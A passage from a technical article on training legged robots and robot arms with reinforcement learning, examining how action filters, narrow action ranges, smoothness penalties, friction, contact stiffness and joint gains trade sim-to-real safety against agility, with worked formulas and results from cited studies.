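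A simulator can protect the joints without narrowing their range if it models the mechanical stops. Tao and colleagues made the simulated joints of BlackPanther2 stiffen sharply near their limits, much as real joints do when they hit a stop. The policy could use the whole range, and the simulation still reproduced the effect of reaching the end of it.

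## Smoothed actions and restricted action ranges

Besides limiting a joint's torque and speed, engineers can restrict the policy's actions. A low-pass filter limits how quickly the target angles can change, and a restricted action range limits how far they can move from a standing pose. Both methods block exploits, but they can also remove the quick or large movements that a robot needs to run, jump or recover from a bad landing.

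### How a filter weakens and delays a motion

The simplest low-pass filter blends each new action with the previous filtered target:

u_t = β · u_(t−1) + (1 − β) · a_t

Here a_t is the policy's action at step t, u_t is the target that reaches the PD controller, and β is the share of the previous target that the filter keeps. If β is 0.8 and the policy's action jumps from 0 to 1 radian, the target moves first to 0.2 rad, then to 0.36 and 0.49, and approaches 1 over the following steps.

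When a leg swings back and forth regularly, the filter reduces the swing and makes it late. If the motion repeats f times per second and the policy acts every T seconds, the motion advances by an angle w = 2πfT between actions. Then

- gain = (1 − β) / √(1 − 2β · cos w + β²)
- delay = arctan[ β · sin w / (1 − β · cos w) ] / (2πf)

The gain is the amplitude after filtering divided by the amplitude before it. For a policy that acts 50 times per second, the formulas give:

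| Frequency of the motion | Amplitude kept, β = 0.8 | Delay, β = 0.8 | Amplitude kept, β = 0.2 | Delay, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 87% | 72 ms | nearly 100% | 5 ms |
| 3 Hz | 51% | 45 ms | 98% | 5 ms |
| 5 Hz | 34% | 30 ms | 95% | 4 ms |
| 10 Hz | 19% | 13 ms | 84% | 3 ms |

Engineers usually define the cut-off frequency as the point where the gain falls to 71%, which halves the signal's power. For β = 0.8 the cut-off is 1.8 Hz, and for β = 0.2 it is 17.6 Hz. A common shortcut, −ln β / (2πT), gives about 13 Hz for β = 0.2. It is less accurate there because it treats the actions as a continuous signal, an approximation that breaks down near 25 Hz, the highest frequency that 50 actions per second can represent.

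The 3 Hz row matters for jumping. In the earlier example of a 0.30 m jump, the legs accelerate the body to 2.4 m/s over 0.2 m. At constant acceleration this takes 0.17 seconds, about half a cycle of a 3 Hz motion. The heavier filter halves such a movement, while the lighter one barely affects it. In *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild*, Wang, Jiang and Chen (2023) used a filter with β = 0.2 on a small quadruped, the Unitree A1, and the robot galloped outdoors.

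### Why the delay can matter more

A policy trained with a filter can learn to make up for the lost amplitude. With β = 0.8, it can swing a leg through 0.2 rad at 3 Hz by commanding almost 0.4 rad. In a regular gait, it can also make up for the delay by commanding each swing 45 ms early.

It can even cancel the filter for a single sudden movement. Rearranging the filter's equation gives the action needed to produce any desired target:

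a_t = (u_t − β · u_(t−1)) / (1 − β)

To move the target by 0.2 rad in one step, the policy has to change its action by a full radian. This works only if the action range is wide enough and the reward does not penalise abrupt changes too heavily. A filter can therefore do more harm when combined with other restrictions than alone.

Landings are harder to prepare for, because a robot without cameras may be unable to predict when its feet will touch the ground. If the policy outputs new joint targets at contact and holds them, a filter with β = 0.8 passes 20% of the change immediately, 49% after 40 ms and 91% after 200 ms. With β = 0.2, it passes 80% immediately and 96% after 20 ms.

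A robot that drops 0.30 m lands at 2.4 m/s. Unless its legs are already braking, the body sinks another 0.1 m in the first 40 ms. If the legs can compress by 0.2 m, that uses half of their travel before half of the correction takes effect. A larger request would speed up the correction, but it can't make up for the time lost before the policy detects the contact.

The same delay affects balance. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, estimate that a legged robot has 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prevent a fall. A filter that takes 0.2 seconds to deliver most of a correction can use up all of that time.

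### Agile robots that use filters

A robot can still be agile when its actions are smoothed by a filter with a fairly low cut-off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) controlled Cassie, a two-legged robot 1.1 m tall, with a policy that acted 33 times per second, and passed its actions through a low-pass filter with a 4 Hz cut-off. The real robot jumped 1.4 m forwards and, in another trial, onto a platform 0.44 m high. With a running policy, it covered 400 m in 2 minutes 34 seconds.

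The researchers trained a policy to jump on the spot with and without the filter, leaving all other settings unchanged. The policy without the filter still learned to jump, but its return levelled off much lower. The researchers attribute this to jittery motion that the policy had trouble suppressing. They compared return, not jump height, and the reward favoured low joint acceleration, so some of the drop in return may come from the jitter itself rather than from worse jumps.

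Li and colleagues also argue that without a filter they would have to reward smoothness more strongly, which could lead the robot to stand still. On this view, using a filter in training can protect a dynamic skill because it avoids the need for a stronger smoothness reward.

The filter may also have helped the policy explore. If the random variations in its actions during training are independent from step to step, a filter with β = 0.8 cuts their typical size to a third but leaves the slowest components almost unchanged. The joints then shake less but can still drift in one direction long enough to move the body.

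*LP-MPPI* (2025) provides some support for this explanation, using a planner that tries random action sequences in a model and needs no trained policy. The researchers filtered the random sequences with cut-offs between 2 and 5 Hz. In simulated walking at 1 m/s, the filtered planner outperformed the standard version by 24% on one quadruped and 41% on another. They attribute the gains partly to controlling the frequencies of the random motions. Because the robots were walking, the test does not measure how much the filter would hinder a running robot.

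In another ablation, *Gait in Eight* (2025), a study of quadrupeds trained directly on the physical robot, compared an ordinary low-pass filter, no filter, and a One-Euro filter, which raises its cut-off when the signal changes quickly. Training without a filter gave the highest return, but the low-pass filter gave the fewest falls. The One-Euro filter was a compromise between the two. These results are consistent with Cassie's higher return with a filter, since a two-legged robot is less stable and jitter probably harms its performance more.

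A filter can also represent a real property of the motors. Yang and colleagues trained Jueying, a 40 kg quadruped, with a 5 Hz filter to rule out abrupt, jerky motions that its real motors could not follow. The robot's trot repeated at 1.67 Hz, well below the cut-off. For a first-order filter that updates much faster than the motion, the gain is approximately

gain = 1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²)

where f_c is the cut-off frequency. The 5 Hz filter therefore passes about 95% of a 1.67 Hz motion, with a delay of 31 ms. A trot also has sharper parts, such as the quick lift of a foot. The components at three times the stride frequency lie at 5 Hz, where the filter keeps 71% of the amplitude. On the real robot, the policy trotted, turned, and restored its balance within a second of tripping.

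A slow machine can tolerate a much heavier filter. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, taught a five-tonne skid-steer loader, a compact construction machine with four wheels and a bucket, to balance and drive on its front wheels. They applied a filter with β = 0.8, at 50 actions per second, to the policy that drives while balancing. The machine could run this policy unfiltered, but the filter improved its behaviour. The loader balanced in place to within 1.6° and drove over bumps 75 cm high.

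The loader's wheels already took 0.24 seconds to respond to a command. The filter delays slow motions by at most another 0.08 seconds, a third of the existing lag. In a simplified model for a comparison controller, the researchers gave the hydraulic drive a time constant of 0.41 seconds, equivalent to a low-pass filter with a cut-off of about 0.4 Hz. The added 1.8 Hz filter therefore removes little of the command signal that the wheels could have followed.

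The result does not carry over to a small legged robot with fast motors. Even among wheeled machines, Lorentz and colleagues found that a 100 kg vehicle needed faster and more precise commands to balance than the loader did. They used a separate policy for the loader's most violent manoeuvre, rocking back and forth at full speed to swing up onto two wheels, and they describe no filter for that policy.

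Making a policy act less often also restricts its actions, because each action lasts longer. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) varied the time between actions for policies that guide a short-range motion planner. When this interval was badly chosen, legged robots often stood still and never learned to step. Robots that could also roll on wheels usually learned to move whatever the interval.

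### Filters that the policy did not train with

A policy trained with a filter can adapt to the filter's effects. Cassie's policy received two seconds of past actions and sensor readings, which Li and colleagues say helps it infer how the whole system, including the filter, responds. Adding a filter only on the real robot introduces a new difference between simulation and reality.

Yang and colleagues filtered Jueying's actions with a 5 Hz cut-off in simulation, but lowered it to 3 Hz on the robot as a precaution against unexpected jerks from the policy. By the formula above, this reduces the gain at the trotting frequency from 95% to 87% and lengthens the delay from 31 to 48 ms. For motion at 5 Hz, the gain drops from 71% to 51%. The robot still trotted and recovered from falls, but the researchers reported no comparison of its speed or recovery time under the two filters.

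Filtering can slow a robot considerably. The Olympus robot rolled in mid-air much more slowly than in simulation, apparently because of a filter added for the test platform. Retraining in a less conservative simulator would not have removed that delay.

Engineers also filter sensor readings. This leaves planned movements fast, but the policy detects a slip or an impact later. A filter on actions instead slows every movement, including those the policy planned well in advance. A first-order 5 Hz filter delays slow signals by about 32 ms, so using one on the readings and another on the actions delays a slow correction by about 64 ms in total. If a robot runs well on flat ground but reacts late to a push, the sensor filters are worth checking first.

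### How a narrow action range limits force

Most policies output numbers that the control software converts to joint angles:

target angle = standing angle + s · action

The factor s is the action scale. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used scales of 0.3 rad for quadrupeds and 0.75 rad for humanoids, with stiffness gains of 20 and 60 respectively. So when a joint is motionless at its standing angle, an action of 1 produces 6 Nm on a quadruped and 45 Nm on a humanoid.

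A small action scale mainly affects early training, when the actions are nearly random. It does not prevent large movements, because the policy can learn to output numbers well above 1. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used a scale of 0.2 on the Go1 so that the robot would start with small movements around its standing pose. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) did the same with a policy that outputs torques directly. It used a scale of 30 Nm on motors that can deliver about 140 Nm, so full torque requires an output of about 4.7.

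Clipping the targets sets a firm limit on them, which can reduce force as well as movement. Suppose the stiffness gain is 20 Nm/rad and the target can move no more than 0.2 rad either side of the standing angle. If the robot crouches so that its knee is 0.3 rad short of that angle, the furthest target is 0.5 rad away and produces 10 Nm. As the leg extends, the torque falls to 4 Nm at the standing angle and reaches zero 0.2 rad beyond it. Damping reduces the torque further while the joint is moving. The robot therefore loses pushing force in the last part of the jump, even if its motors could produce more torque.

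The same range limits how high the feet can lift. For a leg with two 0.3 m links and its knee at a right angle, bending the knee by another 0.2 rad raises the foot about 4 cm. The joint often stops short of its target, so the actual lift is smaller. That lift may be enough on a hard floor, but the feet can drag on grass or soft ground.

How much clipping restricts the robot depends on how tight the clip is and what other limits apply. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) used a much wider range of ±1.2 rad, together with an action filter and the motor's torque–speed envelope.

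A safeguard can also tighten only when the robot is at risk. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a filter for a 14.5 kg jumping quadruped that enforces its limits gradually as the robot approaches them. The policy can use close to maximum torque across the operating range, which the researchers consider crucial for jumping. The real robot jumped 0.75 m vertically, but the researchers do not report a jump with a fixed narrow range for comparison.

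### The quadruped that outgrew its limits

In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) measured the drawbacks of a narrow action range on a real robot. They trained a Unitree Go1 to walk from scratch, entirely on the hardware. Without a simulator, the policy had no simulator errors to exploit, so the narrow range served only to make learning quicker and safer. Each fall risked damaging the robot and added five to ten seconds, the equivalent of 100 to 200 training steps.

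The robot's reward favoured walking forwards as fast as possible while staying upright. The policy acted 20 times per second, and a low-pass filter smoothed its output. The researchers compared two ways of limiting the actions. One was a fixed narrow range from an earlier system that had learned to walk within 20 minutes. The other, which they named APRL, began with small actions and allowed larger ones as the robot gained experience.

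APRL does not clip the actions. It trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, a) − 10 · Σ max(0, |a_i| − ε)

Here Q is the predicted future reward, a_i is the action for joint i, and ε is the current limit. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to how far an action exceeds it. The policy can still exceed the limit if the predicted benefit is large enough.

The limit grows by a fixed amount at every step. A second neural network learns to predict the robot's next state. If its prediction is badly wrong, the robot has probably met unfamiliar conditions, so APRL shrinks the limit by 10% and then resumes expanding it.

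Each policy trained for 80,000 steps, or about 80 minutes. The policy with the fixed action range learned faster at first, then levelled off at a maximum average speed of 0.44 m/s, and the robot dragged its feet and slid across the floor. With the APRL policy, the robot reached 0.62 m/s, about 1.4 times as fast, with a gait like a canter. The robot was therefore capable of walking faster than it learned to with the fixed range.

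APRL also reset its networks' weights periodically to keep them able to learn, so the wider range may not explain the whole difference on the robot. In a more direct test in simulation, run with five random seeds, policies with the fixed range stopped improving at about 0.5 m/s. Policies with the full joint range and no penalty eventually earned far higher returns, though they fell much more often early in training. Smith and colleagues had tried that unrestricted method on the real Go1, but its actions were too aggressive for them to collect even a small amount of data.

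In simulation, APRL came close to the unrestricted policies' final speed and return with far fewer falls. Other ways of applying the limit worked less well. Expanding the action range on a fixed schedule, rather than in response to prediction errors, led to too many falls, and clipping the actions made this worse. Moving the penalty on large actions into the reward produced a policy that earned a high return without walking forwards.

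The researchers then tested the real policies on new surfaces, with at least three runs each. Without further training, APRL completed the course about twice as fast as the restricted policy on grass and on a slippery 5° ramp, and almost four times as fast on a memory-foam mattress. The restricted robot tried to slide over the foam, while the APRL robot lifted its feet higher.

The result reversed when they froze the thigh joint of the right rear leg. The restricted policy performed much better at first, possibly because its small, sliding steps depended less on a strong push from each leg. APRL overcame the problem after a few minutes of further training. The narrow range thus gave some protection against a fault that neither policy had trained for, but it made the robot slower on every other test.

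Both speeds are low by current standards, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their gaits were worse than those trained in simulation. The experiment is still useful because it compares a restricted action range with an expanding one on the same robot.

Some training schedules tighten the range instead. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained robot arms with relatively large steps, then reduced the action scale before moving to real hardware. An abrupt switch risked destabilising the policy, so a curriculum reduced the scale gradually, based on the policy's success rate. This lets the policy discover a skill before it has to perform it with smaller movements, but it does not help if the final range is too small for the skill.

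### Smoothness built into the network

Engineers can also train the network to respond less sharply to its inputs. A policy π is Lipschitz continuous if a change in its readings never changes its actions by more than a fixed multiple, L:

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

If L is 2 and the only change is a tilt of 0.05 rad, no joint target can move by more than 0.1 rad. With a stiffness gain of 20, this changes the torque by at most 2 Nm.

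Unlike a low-pass filter, a Lipschitz bound on the policy adds no delay. A hard landing changes many readings at once, so the policy can still respond with a large, immediate change in its targets. But at the start of a slip the readings have hardly changed, so a policy with a low bound can respond only weakly. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid studies used such constraints mainly to reduce oscillation, and typically applied the same bound in every direction. A bound chosen to limit the effect of noise in one sensor may then also weaken the response to a real tilt.

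Training usually enforces the bound only approximately, through a penalty. The one in *DAMP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, is

E[ ‖∇_s log π(a | s)‖² ]

The gradient ∇_s measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the state s. For a policy that draws a single action from a bell curve with mean μ and fixed width σ, the penalty is ‖∇_s μ‖² / σ², so doubling the steepness of the response quadruples the penalty. If the penalty's weight is too high, the policy can reduce the penalty by reacting less to everything, including a stumble.

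*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for training humanoids, uses a related method called L2C2. The method picks a random point between two consecutive sets of readings and penalises the difference between the policy's action at that point and its action at the first set.

They tested the method on an eight-second dance by the Unitree G1 humanoid. In 15 simulated runs, L2C2 reduced joint acceleration, jerk, violations of joint limits and the share of movement energy above 10 Hz. The benefit grew as they added sensor noise. Policies trained with and without L2C2 both performed the dance on the real robot, but the motors oscillated audibly under the policy trained without it.

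This is good evidence that L2C2 removes unwanted vibration while preserving at least one fairly dynamic skill. It is weak evidence about top speed, because a recorded dance fixes the timing of each movement and a policy that slows down loses reward. Zhao and colleagues did not test running. In parkour, which requires quick movements, *Acrobotics* (2025) found that a penalty on changes between consecutive actions was crucial to success, so some smoothing can help there too.

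These recent ablations measured return, falls, vibration or task success. None varied the smoothing strength and recorded the robot's top speed or jump height at each setting, so they do not show how strong smoothing can be before the robot starts to lose skills.

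## Pessimistic contact and friction: cautious steps, hard grips and stiff joints

Legged robots and robot hands work by pushing on things, so what they can do also depends on how the floor or the object pushes back. A simulator's contact model computes two forces wherever surfaces touch. The normal force keeps the surfaces from passing through each other, and friction resists sliding. In the usual model, a foot or finger holds its place as long as

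friction force ≤ μ · normal force

where μ is the coefficient of friction. Engineers can make contact harsher in several ways, each aimed at different exploits:

| Setting | Exploits it targets | Skills it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lower friction | Push-offs, turns and fingertip grips that would slip on the real surface | Quick starts and stops, sharp turns, light grips |
| No bounce | Hops that use energy returned by a springy simulated floor | Little, if the real floor barely bounces |
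| Softer ground | Push-offs that need a perfectly firm floor | Some jump height |
| Stickier floor | Feet that slide along instead of stepping | Deliberate slides and pivots |
| Rough ground | Gaits that clear a perfectly flat floor by a millimetre | Low, economical steps |
| Harsher impacts | Landings that the simulated contact cushions for free | Jumps and fast footfalls |

The bounce setting usually matters least. Simulators describe bounce by the coefficient of restitution, e, which is the rebound speed divided by the impact speed. A dropped object returns to e² times its original height. *HuMBLE* drew this coefficient for its robots' feet from the range 0 to 0.2, so a simulated foot would regain at most 4% of the height it fell from. Setting the coefficient to zero would have little effect on a robot that gets its upward speed from its motors.

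Changing the stiffness of the contact has larger effects. Suppose the floor acts like a spring of stiffness k, and a lower leg of mass m hits it at speed v. The spring has to absorb the leg's kinetic energy, which gives a peak force of

F = v · √(k · m)

A 0.5 kg lower leg landing at 1 m/s produces an impact force of about 160 N on a floor with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m and about 320 N on one four times as stiff. If the reward function deducts points for impact force, a fast footfall loses more points on the stiffer floor, which pushes training towards a policy that puts its feet down slowly.

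A softer floor cushions landings, but it also gives way during a push-off. For example, a 12 kg robot jumps 30 cm from a rigid floor if it pushes with 2.5 times its body weight while its body rises 20 cm. On a floor with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, its feet sink 1.8 cm further during the push than when it is standing. Its body then rises only 18.2 cm during the push, and the jump drops to about 27 cm. Because a soft floor makes takeoff harder but landing easier, an engineer who wants to be cautious about both needs to simulate more than one floor stiffness.

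### Low friction and short steps

On level ground, the total vertical force on a robot's feet averages its weight, mg, over a steady stride. Friction can supply at most μ times that force, so the robot's average horizontal acceleration cannot exceed μg. This limit is 2.9 m/s² at μ = 0.3 and 7.8 m/s² at μ = 0.8. The robot can briefly exceed it by pushing hard, because its feet then carry more than its weight, but they carry less at other moments in the stride.

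Turning uses the same friction. A robot moving at speed v and turning at rate ω accelerates sideways at v · ω, so

v · ω ≤ μg

If it also brakes or speeds up at rate a, the two accelerations combine at right angles:

a² + (v · ω)² ≤ (μg)²

A robot that needs all its friction to stop therefore has none left for steering around an obstacle.

Friction limits the length of a step too. Suppose the force on a foot points along the line from the foot to the hip, which is at height h. When the foot is a horizontal distance x from the point below the hip, the ratio of horizontal to vertical force is x/h. The foot slips if this ratio exceeds μ. It can therefore touch down at most μh in front of the hip and must leave the ground by the time it is μh behind, a total travel of 2μh. The table applies these formulas to a robot running at 3 m/s with its hips 0.3 m above the floor:

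| | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stopping distance | 1.5 m | 0.6 m |
| Fastest turn | 56° per second | 150° per second |
| Longest foot travel on the ground | 0.18 m | 0.48 m |
| Time for that travel | 0.06 s | 0.16 s |

On the more slippery floor, each foot spends less than half as long on the ground, so the robot has to step more than twice as often to keep its feet down for the same share of the time. It can keep each foot down longer by using its hip motors to point the contact force closer to vertical, but this also tends to pitch the body.

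At a friction coefficient of 0.3, a legged robot should brake early, turn widely and keep its feet close beneath it. A policy trained for that friction starts braking almost a metre sooner than it needs to on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8. Most policies cannot measure friction before they load a foot, so they cannot safely find out that they could brake later.

Low friction affects steady running in a straight line least, because such running needs almost no average horizontal force. In the simulated tests of Hound's top speed, the robot accelerated at only 1 m/s², which even the slippery floor would allow. An engineer who compares friction settings by steady speed alone could miss most of the lost agility.

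Two recent projects with fast robots kept their lowest friction above 0.3. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a Unitree Go1 to run among obstacles with friction between 0.4 and 1.1. *HuMBLE* trained the Unitree G1 humanoid with friction between 0.6 and 1.3 for a foot at rest and between 0.5 and 0.9 for a sliding one. The lowest value, 0.4, still allows an average acceleration of 3.9 m/s². Both robots ran on real ground, though neither result shows how much a lower limit would have reduced performance.

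It is also unclear how often engineers need to lower friction. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, tested policies for Laikago, an early Unitree quadruped, under extra weight, delays, pushes and slopes. They left out floor friction because in their experience it had not been a significant obstacle to transfer. Their robot walked, trotted and paced at moderate speeds, so the same may not hold for sprints and sharp turns, which come much closer to the friction limit.

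### Rough ground without timid running

A perfectly flat simulated floor lets a policy learn gaits that would trip over a cable. He and colleagues mixed flat ground with rough ground and low blocks to prevent unstable gaits that exploited the simulator. The height differences grew from zero to 7 cm as the policy improved, so it did not face the largest bumps before it could run.

The Go1 still reached a peak speed of 3.1 m/s and averaged 2.3 m/s on an outdoor run around bins and up a grassy slope. Rough ground therefore doesn't have to make a robot cautious, at least when the reward favours speed, as it did here. The gait is less informative because the reward also penalised lifting all four feet at once, so any missing flight phase could come from that penalty instead of the terrain.

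### Why stiff joints fight the ground

Joint stiffness is set in the controller, not the contact model, but it determines much of what happens when contact comes at the wrong time. If a foot lands early, the ground stops the joint while its target position keeps moving, and the PD controller applies more torque as the gap grows.

Suppose a joint is exerting 10 Nm to support a load when the foot lands early and holds the joint 0.1 rad further from its target. The torque rises by 4 Nm (40%) with a stiffness gain of 40 Nm/rad, and by 16 Nm (160%) with a gain of 160 Nm/rad. If the foot is 0.25 m from the joint's axis, those increases add 16 N and 64 N of force at the foot.

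Xie and colleagues compared these two gains on Laikago. With a gain of 40, the joints stayed far from their targets, so the policy in effect used the targets to choose forces. With a gain of 160, the joints followed their targets closely, and the policy controlled positions. They trained three trotting policies at each gain and increased each disturbance in simulation until the robot fell:

| Greatest disturbance survived | Gain 40 | Gain 160 |
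|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 18 kg |
| Sideways push lasting 5 s | 50 N | 18 N |
| Delay | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 10° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 5° |

The stiff policies withstood only about a third of the sideways push. They carried more weight on average, but the amount varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 12 kg). The trot trained with a gain of 40 transferred to the real robot, but the one trained with a gain of 160 failed, even with randomised dynamics in training. The stiff robot's motion was sensitive to the timing of contact. When a foot was late reaching the ground, it sometimes kicked backwards through the air, because the policy's timing relied on the foot already pushing on the floor.

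Early contact caused the trouble in a later study of TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid. Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023), in *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, trained walking policies on a flat floor and then put a box 1 cm high in the robot's path. In simulation, they tried each policy at 25 walking speeds up to 0.5 m/s and counted the runs without a fall. They expressed each gain as a fraction of the one used by the robot's conventional controller:

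| Stiffness gain | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 15 of 25 |
| 1/16 | 18 of 25 |
| 1/32 | 22 of 25 |
| 1/64 | 22 of 25 |
| 1/128 | 25 of 25 |

A policy that commanded torques directly, without a PD controller, never fell. On the real robot, the policy with a PD controller lost its balance on the obstacle, while the torque policy walked over it. On flat ground, the real robot stamped as it walked with the PD controller, and its feet struck the floor with about 1,800 N, compared with less than 1,400 N in simulation. The torque policy's impacts were similar in simulation and on the real robot.

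Low stiffness also has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues could not train TOCABI to run in simulation with gains of 1/4 or 1/8 and needed 1/2, 64 times the gain that did best with the box. They also tested the torque and PD walking policies on 4,870 random combinations of mass, delay, leg length and other properties. The torque policy survived 74% and the PD policy 71%, a much smaller difference than with the box. The PD policy coped better than the torque policy with changes in mass and motor strength, but worse with changes in leg length, which alter the timing of contact.

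### Stiffness that the policy learns

A low gain does not guarantee a compliant robot, because the policy can move the target in response to a push. Suppose a push displaces a joint by a small angle, and the policy shifts the target c times as far in the opposite direction. The torque that resists the push is then

τ = Kp · (1 + c) · displacement

With a gain of 20 and c = 3, the policy moves the target against the push by three times the displacement, and the joint resists as if its gain were 80. If the policy instead moves the target in the direction of the push by half the displacement, c is −0.5 and the joint behaves as if its gain were 10.

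In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) deliberately trained stiff behaviour with a soft controller by applying random forces and using a reward that fell sharply when the robot left its target pose. They also got soft behaviour from a stiff controller by making the reward less sensitive to the pose and penalising rapid changes in the actions. Strong random pushes are a common conservative setting, and a robot trained with them can learn to brace itself if it is also rewarded for holding an exact pose.

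The gain still matters at the moment of impact, because a policy that acts 50 times per second can take up to 20 ms to respond, and until then the controller's stiffness determines the force. This helps reconcile *Tune to Learn* with the experiments on Laikago and TOCABI, where badly timed footfalls caused much of the trouble.

Bronars and colleagues also found successful policies at every extreme of stiffness and damping they tried, after retuning how the policy's outputs became joint targets for each setting. Their seven simulated tasks included humanoid walking and turning a cube in a robot hand. TOCABI may therefore have failed to learn to walk at full gain because of the way its gain combined with other settings. At half that gain, it learned to walk only when Kim and colleagues reduced the random variation in its actions.

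Stiff controllers appeal to engineers worried about the reality gap because they are easier to simulate. For a real Franka arm, the best-fitting simulation of a stiff, heavily damped controller had less than a tenth of the error of the fits for other settings. But when Bronars and colleagues ran trained policies on the arm, this kind of controller gave the largest differences between simulation and reality. The usual failure was rapid oscillation, which persisted when they varied the simulator's parameters by 10% in training. They suggest that a stiff controller turns small errors into large torques, and the policy then reacts to those torques. Across all the gains they tested, making the policy act 10 times per second instead of 100 cut the share of oscillating runs from 21.8% to 5.0%. The arm only reached through free space, so these figures do not measure how it would have handled contact.

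### The stiff ankles of a Unitree G1

Engineers have also used harsher contact to counter stiffness. *HuMBLE* reports that the ankles barely yielded when its final policy was first run on a Unitree G1. This had caused no problem in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The ankle's stiffness gain was 40, half that of the knee, and the paper describes the stiffness as emerging in the learned behaviour. The simulated floor was flat, so the feet met a narrow range of angles and the policy had little reason to learn to yield.

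Training began with a teacher policy that learned to copy recorded human motion, and later phases turned it into the final policy. The researchers kept the floor flat for the first half of the teacher's training, so that it could learn a natural gait, then made the floor rough for the rest of training, including the later phases. To make the rough floor, they placed a grid of points 10 cm apart, moved each point up or down by as much as 2.5 cm, and joined them into a continuous surface. Neighbouring points could differ in height by up to 5 cm, giving slopes of up to about 27°. The rough floor exposed the policy to a much wider range of ankle angles and impacts.

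The paper does not report ankle stiffness measurements or stumble counts from before and after the change, so it is unclear how much the rough ground helped. The finished policy was not slow, however. When commanded to move at 1.79 m/s, the real G1 had a steady speed that was off by 0.08 m/s, compared with 0.07 m/s in simulation, and it could also sprint.

If the rough ground did soften the ankles, it had the opposite effect to the random pushes in *Tune to Learn*, probably because the rewards differed. The arm in that study was rewarded for holding one exact pose, so it did better by resisting every force. The G1 was rewarded for continuing to walk, which is easier on uneven ground if the ankles give way a little.

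### Friction and grip force

A hand that expects slippery objects has to squeeze harder. Suppose two fingers hold an object of mass m between them, each pressing with force N. Friction at the two contacts can support at most 2μN, so

N ≥ mg / (2μ)

To hold a 0.5 kg object, each finger must press with at least 8.2 N at μ = 0.3, but only 3.1 N at μ = 0.8. Lifting the object with an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² raises these forces to 12.3 N and 4.6 N. If the object would break at 6 N, no policy can hold it in the low-friction simulator, even though the real hand could lift it safely.

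A hard grip also makes it difficult to move an object within the hand. To slide along a surface, a fingertip has to overcome friction equal to μ times the normal force. If a policy learned its grip at μ = 0.3 but the real coefficient is 0.8, each fingertip needs 6.5 N to slide, compared with 2.5 N for the lightest grip that would hold the object. The policy may have to let go and grasp again where a lighter grip would have let the object turn.

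The extra force also makes the fingers close much further and faster if the object slips out, because their target angle is set further beyond its surface. With a stiffness gain of 1 Nm/rad and a fingertip 5 cm from the joint, pressing with 8.2 N requires a target 0.41 rad beyond the surface, compared with 0.15 rad for 3.1 N.

### A friction setting that stopped a robot from learning to grasp

There is little direct evidence for these effects in manipulation. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) provides the clearest test of a contact setting. It trained a UR5e industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper to assemble parts, and recorded whether the arm learned to grasp but not how hard it squeezed.

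An earlier training system, OmniReset, had given the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100. By the formula above, a finger then needed to press with only 0.025 N to hold half a kilogram. The simulator also used the higher of the two surfaces' coefficients at each contact, so a slippery object was no harder to hold than a rough one. Training was easy, but almost any touch from both sides held the object in place, even when the grasp was physically implausible. The researchers identified these grasps as a significant source of the reality gap.

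Lowering the friction removed the exploit, but the policies then failed to learn at all. To find the lowest workable value, the researchers trained the arm to insert a rod into a hole with pad friction of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, keeping all other settings the same. Only 2 gave stable training, so they used it for every task.

A likely explanation for this result is that the early, nearly random movements seldom produced a grasp that held, so the policy had too few successes to learn from. The physics of holding the rod is a less likely explanation, because lowering the friction coefficient from 2 to 1.5 raises the necessary grip force by only a third. The researchers give no measured friction for the real pads, so it is unclear which of the lower values were conservative. Any value at or below the real pads' friction would have caused a lost skill, since the real arm did learn to insert the rod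 after training at 2.

The runs kept friction fixed, so they don't show whether a policy that learned to grasp at a friction of 2 could then have adapted to 0.5. Starting with forgiving physics is a familiar approach, and some parkour training lets robots pass through obstacles at first, but it doesn't always help. The researchers' main runs began in zero gravity and increased gravity as the policy improved. A Franka arm trained this way to screw a nut onto a bolt succeeded in 70% of simulated attempts, compared with 69% when trained without the curriculum.

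On the real UR5e, policies that grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than those that exploited simulated contact. The task board caused the opposite problem to slippery simulated pads. Some policies had learned to turn parts by pressing them against the board, which did not work well on the real board's smooth, polished acrylic. The researchers covered it with tape, partly to add friction and partly to stop reflections from confusing the camera. Changing the real surface to suit the policies is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

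### Insertion forces, where high friction is the harsher setting

Low friction makes it harder to grip a part but easier to push it into a hole. If a misaligned peg presses sideways against the hole with a force S, the robot has to push with at least μS to slide it in, where μ is the friction coefficient. For a sideways force of 7 N, that is 4.2 N at μ = 0.6 and 7.7 N at μ = 1.1. A robot limited to pushing with 6.5 N can insert the peg at the lower friction, but must realign it first at the higher. Lowering every friction coefficient in the simulator is therefore pessimistic for gripping but optimistic for insertion.

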